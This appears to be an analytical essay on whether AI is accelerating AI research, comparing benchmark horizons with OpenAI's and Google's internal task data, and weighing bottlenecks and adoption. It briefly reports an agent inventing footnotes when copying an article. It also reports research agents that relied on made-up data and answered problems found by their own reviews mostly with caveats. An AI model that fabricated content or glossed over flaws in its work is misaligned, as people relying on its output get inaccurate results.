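One argument on their side is that AI must help more and more even to hold progress steady at double its former pace. Suppose labour were the only input and a company used to keep progress steady by hiring enough people to double its research labour each year. At twice the pace, it uses up two years' worth of easy ideas in one year, so it needs four times as much labour a year later. If hiring still provides only a doubling, AI has to provide another doubling every year to keep the pace from falling. So if AI has kept Anthropic at a higher speed for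 many months, its help has probably been growing.

The employees' estimates seem to show this growth. The Indian Express reports that the 12-fold gain with the best internal model was double what employees had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If they exaggerated by the same factor both times, AI's help still doubled. But an informal poll is a poor way to measure even a change, because enthusiasm for an impressive new model might have led employees to exaggerate more the second time.

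Experiments may limit how much AI can speed up research. If they take up half of a project's time and AI can't shorten them, even infinitely fast researchers would still need half the original time. AI could reduce this delay by choosing better experiments or by getting the same information from smaller ones. METR saw no evidence of a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in that conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more detailed information. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of those bottlenecks.

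Extending trends in automation doesn't settle the question either. Zvi quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The index rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. It would reach 100 percent in early 2028 if it kept gaining 25 points every six months, but in mid-November 2026 if it kept multiplying by 26 over the same interval. The projected date depends on the assumed shape of the curve, and the final tasks may be much harder to automate than the first.

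Past forecasts are also a reason to be cautious about assuming that the loop is weak. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who had doubted Anthropic's fourfold claim, expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is far above that range, though the low end of METR's range just reaches it.

A further rise in the rate would be better evidence of a self-sustaining loop than another year at 29 points. If Anthropic's models gained 40 or 50 points in the following year without faster growth in computing power, it would be hard to attribute the gain to a one-off improvement in tools. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's analysis of its own speed, and outsiders will be able to test some of METR's data as the company releases its newer models.

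## Do the measured gains appear in real work?

A model that improves twice as fast on benchmarks may not improve twice as fast at the work people want done. OpenAI and Google have published some evidence on this from tasks their own staff gave to AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, used this evidence to argue that AI is far less capable in real work than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing.

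Naam challenges an inference that many people make. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, quotes a critic who holds that METR's time horizon, the ECI and RE-Bench have all grown exponentially, and that extending those trends suggests "very short timelines". Naam disputes that these benchmark results describe what AI can do in a job, though he doesn't dispute the results themselves.

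### What the companies measured

OpenAI published its first figures in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). It used an AI agent to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks set by its researchers, excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, and grouped the rest by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

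In an earlier article on those figures, Naam reported that agents succeeded without help on 86 percent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their 80 percent horizon was roughly 15 minutes over the seven months, and about the same in July alone.

OpenAI's November update, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), gives unaided success rates for longer tasks:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
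|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

From the November data, Naam estimates an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes, after adjusting upwards because some requests may have been ambiguous or impossible and some of the agents' tools were faulty. His figure for Google is nine minutes, from a chart that covers only one period and so shows a level but not a rate of progress. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) is consistent with a modest level. It concludes that AI has automated some parts of AI research, but that people remain involved and research as a whole hasn't significantly accelerated.

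To compare these figures with the benchmarks, Naam used the rule of thumb that a 5-point rise in ECI corresponds to a doubling of METR's horizon. The benchmark-based estimates are about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times its figure. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

### How fast the real horizon has grown

Closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, that would take less than two years if AI's horizon in real work grew as fast as its horizon on benchmarks. But according to Naam, OpenAI's 80 percent horizon in real work grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

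OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. METR's curve has two unknowns, the horizon and the slope, and each month has two success rates. Suppose that the typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints. In October, ln(p/(1−p)) was −0.16 for the shorter group and −0.62 for the longer one. It fell by 0.46 as task length doubled, so the slope is 0.46/ln 2, or 0.66. The same steps for March give a slope of 1.0, and the horizons follow:

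| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6× |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3× |

OpenAI's models have been gaining 16.4 points a year on the company's internal version of the ECI, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At that rate, they would gain 9.6 points in seven months, and by the rule of thumb the horizon should have grown 3.8-fold.

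So Naam's conclusion depends heavily on the 80 percent threshold, at which the horizon in real work barely moved. At 50 percent, the horizon doubled about 1.4 times, compared with the 1.9 the benchmarks implied, which is slower, but not dramatically. OpenAI's agents got much better at tasks that take hours but hardly more reliable at tasks that take minutes.

This calculation is fragile because it uses success on tasks that take several hours to estimate a horizon of minutes. If the slope were the same in both months, both horizons would have grown about fourfold, as fast as the benchmarks implied, but the 80 percent horizon in March would be about seven minutes, half of what Naam read from OpenAI's earlier chart. Separate slopes therefore seem more accurate, though OpenAI changed its method between the two reports.

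Reliability on short tasks might plausibly stay flat because some requests are impossible for any model, however good. If one request in ten is impossible, a model must succeed at 89 percent of the possible ones to succeed 80 percent of the time overall. With October's slope, this makes the measured 80 percent horizon nearly three times too short, but the 50 percent horizon only 1.4 times too short. Naam allowed for this problem and found that his conclusions hardly changed. That is fair as far as the level is concerned, since even a threefold correction would leave an 11-fold gap.

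### Are the tasks comparable?

A larger part of the gap may come from how people estimate the length of a task. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to the project, and on METR's own software such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know the project, the 33-fold gap shrinks to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Naam accepts that familiarity could account for as much as a factor of 10, but still considers the rest a major discrepancy. The nine-hour figure is also an estimate from ECI scores, not a METR measurement.

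Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices change as the models improve. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that this might explain part of the rise in its success rates. People may have learned what agents are good at and given them more of that work.

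The success rate can also fall when AI improves, because researchers trust it with harder tasks. Suppose that researchers delegate 60 easy tasks, of which AI completes 90 percent, and 40 hard ones, of which it completes 20 percent. It succeeds at 62 out of 100. A new model still completes 90 percent of the easy tasks and now completes 40 percent of the hard ones, so researchers delegate 20 easy tasks and 80 hard ones. The better model succeeds at only 50 out of 100. Grouping tasks by length reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because tasks of the same length also vary in difficulty.

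The mix of tasks matters because success rates vary widely between kinds of work. In OpenAI's November figures, agents succeeded at 79 percent of requests to monitor a training run and 72 percent of technical questions. Their success rate was 35 percent for launching training runs, 29 percent for building environments to train and test models, and 25 percent for writing code for the systems that run them. The average would rise if researchers asked agents to monitor more training runs, even if the agents hadn't improved.

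Benchmark tasks come with complete instructions, so an agent never has to ask what somebody meant, whereas people in an office ask each other such questions all day. If a researcher answers one question while an agent does a six-hour task, the task doesn't count as unaided, even though the agent has saved the researcher most of six hours. OpenAI's staff do find the agents useful. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer who had a 2024 model, according to Infobae.

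On the other hand, if an agent needs help at unpredictable moments, someone has to stay available. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of effort to correct. For someone who wants to leave an agent alone overnight, unaided success is the right measure, and Naam is right that it is much lower than the benchmark horizons suggest.

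### Clean tests and messy jobs

Differences in counting probably can't explain the whole gap between benchmark gains and gains in real work. One likely cause of the rest is that benchmarks use tasks that are easy to grade.

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic job tasks, was meant to come closer to real work. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after its release, and Epoch AI thought that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. Yet the economic effects of AI remained muted. Epoch's explanation, which is close to Newman's, is that a test has to be quick and repeatable, so its designers choose self-contained tasks with a clear end.

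In February 2026, an Epoch researcher gave AI agents three tasks from his work. Claude Code built a working copy of an interactive economic model, but many of its predictions were badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that still needed rewriting from scratch after about 40 comments. The third task was copying a finished article into a newsletter, which the researcher found the most tedious of the three and which normally took him about two hours. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the article but made up the footnotes.

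One person's judgement of three tasks is weak evidence, and those models are now old. But Epoch's staff were still not satisfied when they tried the two leading models on real tasks in November. Epoch also cites a finding that METR's horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a screen and clicking than for METR's usual tasks. The horizons for screen work have grown about as fast, though, doubling roughly twice a year. AI can therefore be much worse at some kinds of work than at the benchmark tasks and still be improving at about the same rate.

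Kirgis, Schwartz and colleagues made a more careful comparison in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers for their research questions, then gave those questions to AI agents along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The researchers who had supplied the questions reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

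The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but gave them up after trying them on poor or made-up data. Neither agent changed its approach much after the first day, and both stopped with more than half of their API budget unspent. When their own automated reviews found problems, they mostly added caveats. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and there were only two papers. Still, a test with a clear score would probably miss these failures, because the agents could have used the score to tell when they were on the wrong track.

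### More code, not much more software

Even when AI speeds up a task, people can fail to benefit. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported on 802 developers whose number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code, had doubled. That is a large increase in output, but twice as many pull requests may contain less than twice as much useful work.

In September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent, while software releases rose by only 30 percent and downloads showed no matching rise. With a 180 percent increase, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. If downloads didn't rise at all, the average release got 23 percent fewer downloads.

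A single step that AI doesn't speed up could produce the gap between coding and releases. Suppose that a release takes 100 hours, of which 36 are coding and 64 are deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it. If AI makes coding k times as fast and changes nothing else, the number of releases per hour of work rises by a factor of

100/(64 + 36/k).

| Speed of coding | Hours per release | Releases |
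|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 | 1× |
| 2.8× | 76.9 | 1.30× |
| 10× | 67.6 | 1.48× |
| 100× | 64.4 | 1.55× |
| Infinitely fast | 64 | 1.56× |

The split of 36 and 64 hours was chosen to fit the 30 percent rise, so the match isn't evidence that the split is right. But the table does show that output can be a poor measure of capability. Between the second and fourth rows, coding becomes about 36 times as fast but releases rise by less than a fifth, so someone who tracked only releases would think that AI had almost stopped improving.

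The same arithmetic can produce sudden gains. If coding is ten times as fast and AI then halves the other 64 hours, a release takes 35.6 hours, and releases jump from 1.48 to 2.8 times the original number. If coding still took 36 hours, halving the other hours would raise releases to only 1.47 times the original number.

Epoch expects the slow step to keep moving from one task to another. For example, its staff write questions in advance for podcast interviews. If AI could write better ones, the staff would still have to think of good follow-up questions during the conversation. Shipper similarly says that automation creates work for experts. But people may not always be better than AI at the new slow step. Epoch's researcher expects AI to take over his job some years after it can do the three tasks he tested.

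Downloads may be limited by how much time people have to try new apps, which doesn't increase when AI writes software faster.

### What slow adoption can explain

New technology also takes time to spread, even when it works, because people have to learn what it is good for and reorganise their work around it. This is visible even inside OpenAI, where researchers can all use the same models. In mid-August, the median researcher used a little over $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That rose to $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day, nearly ten times the median. Better models probably explain part of the growth, but not the differences between researchers.

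Slow effects on the economy are therefore weak evidence that capabilities are improving slowly. If AI became twice as capable this year, a company that hadn't yet adopted it would see no benefit, and a company whose output was limited by a step AI doesn't speed up might see very little. An economic boom would likewise be weak evidence of rapid improvement, because it could come from companies adopting models that had stopped improving.

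Slow adoption can explain why few companies use AI, but not why AI fails when people do use it. OpenAI's researchers are among the keenest and most expert users, yet their agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October. A slow step elsewhere in the process can't explain those failures either, because it would reduce the value of a finished task, not the chance of finishing it. The most likely causes are messy tasks, missing context and weak judgment, which are all limits on capability that benchmarks mostly miss.

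A lack of economic effects would be stronger evidence if it persisted after those other explanations no longer applied. If companies had used agents heavily for years and reorganised around them but still gained little, it would be hard to argue that the benchmarks were measuring something useful.

### Does real-world testing limit the pace?

Slow contact with the real world could also slow the growth of capabilities. In the April 2025 exchange with Cotra, Narayanan argued that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. An AI that books travel has to encounter unusual cases in real bookings before it can learn to handle them, and that often means working inside real organisations. Developers have to wait for failures to occur, and customers don't like having products tested on them.

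The limit is tighter where mistakes do more harm. Narayanan pointed out that a research assistant that drafts a report is more useful than an agent that shops, because a bad draft does little harm compared with a purchase that wastes money. Epoch's researcher faced this risk when ChatGPT's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent his garbled article to more than 10,000 subscribers.

Cotra replied that AI might learn most of what it needs from games, code and simulations, where companies can generate endless practice. If the skills carry over, she suggested, an AI might need only 10,000 examples from a real job instead of 10 million. At 100 examples a day, collecting 10,000 would take 100 days, while 10 million would take 274 years. Companies can shorten both times by the same factor by collecting examples from many customers at once.

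She also doubted that reliability has to come from fixing odd cases one at a time. She thought current AI lacked a few specific abilities, especially noticing its own mistakes and learning from a few examples. An AI that matched humans at these might become reliable at many kinds of work at about the same time.

Narayanan agreed that this was the right thing to test. It would count heavily against his speed limit if a company worked mostly in the lab to develop a real-world skill such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. The results since then are mixed. Newsroom America similarly describes the central question about METR's November findings as how far progress on tasks that a computer can check carries over to work that is harder to judge. Models are still weaker at the harder-to-judge work, as Narayanan would expect. But OpenAI's success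 rate on real tasks of four to eight hours in a real organisation nearly tripled in seven months.

Narayanan's limit may matter least in AI research. The company that builds the AI also employs the people who use it, keeps the records of every failure and bears the consequences of most mistakes. If companies concentrated on this field, as Cotra feared, AI research could advance quickly even while the limit held for travel agents and lawyers.

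She asked what he would think if companies' internal records showed them handing broad decisions to AI, up to the level of a team leader. He said that would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. OpenAI's reports now include some records of this kind. In September, only a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote was high-level planning. In November, the researchers interviewed about GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas. Some of those who worked on pre-training GPT-6.2 Astra said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights.
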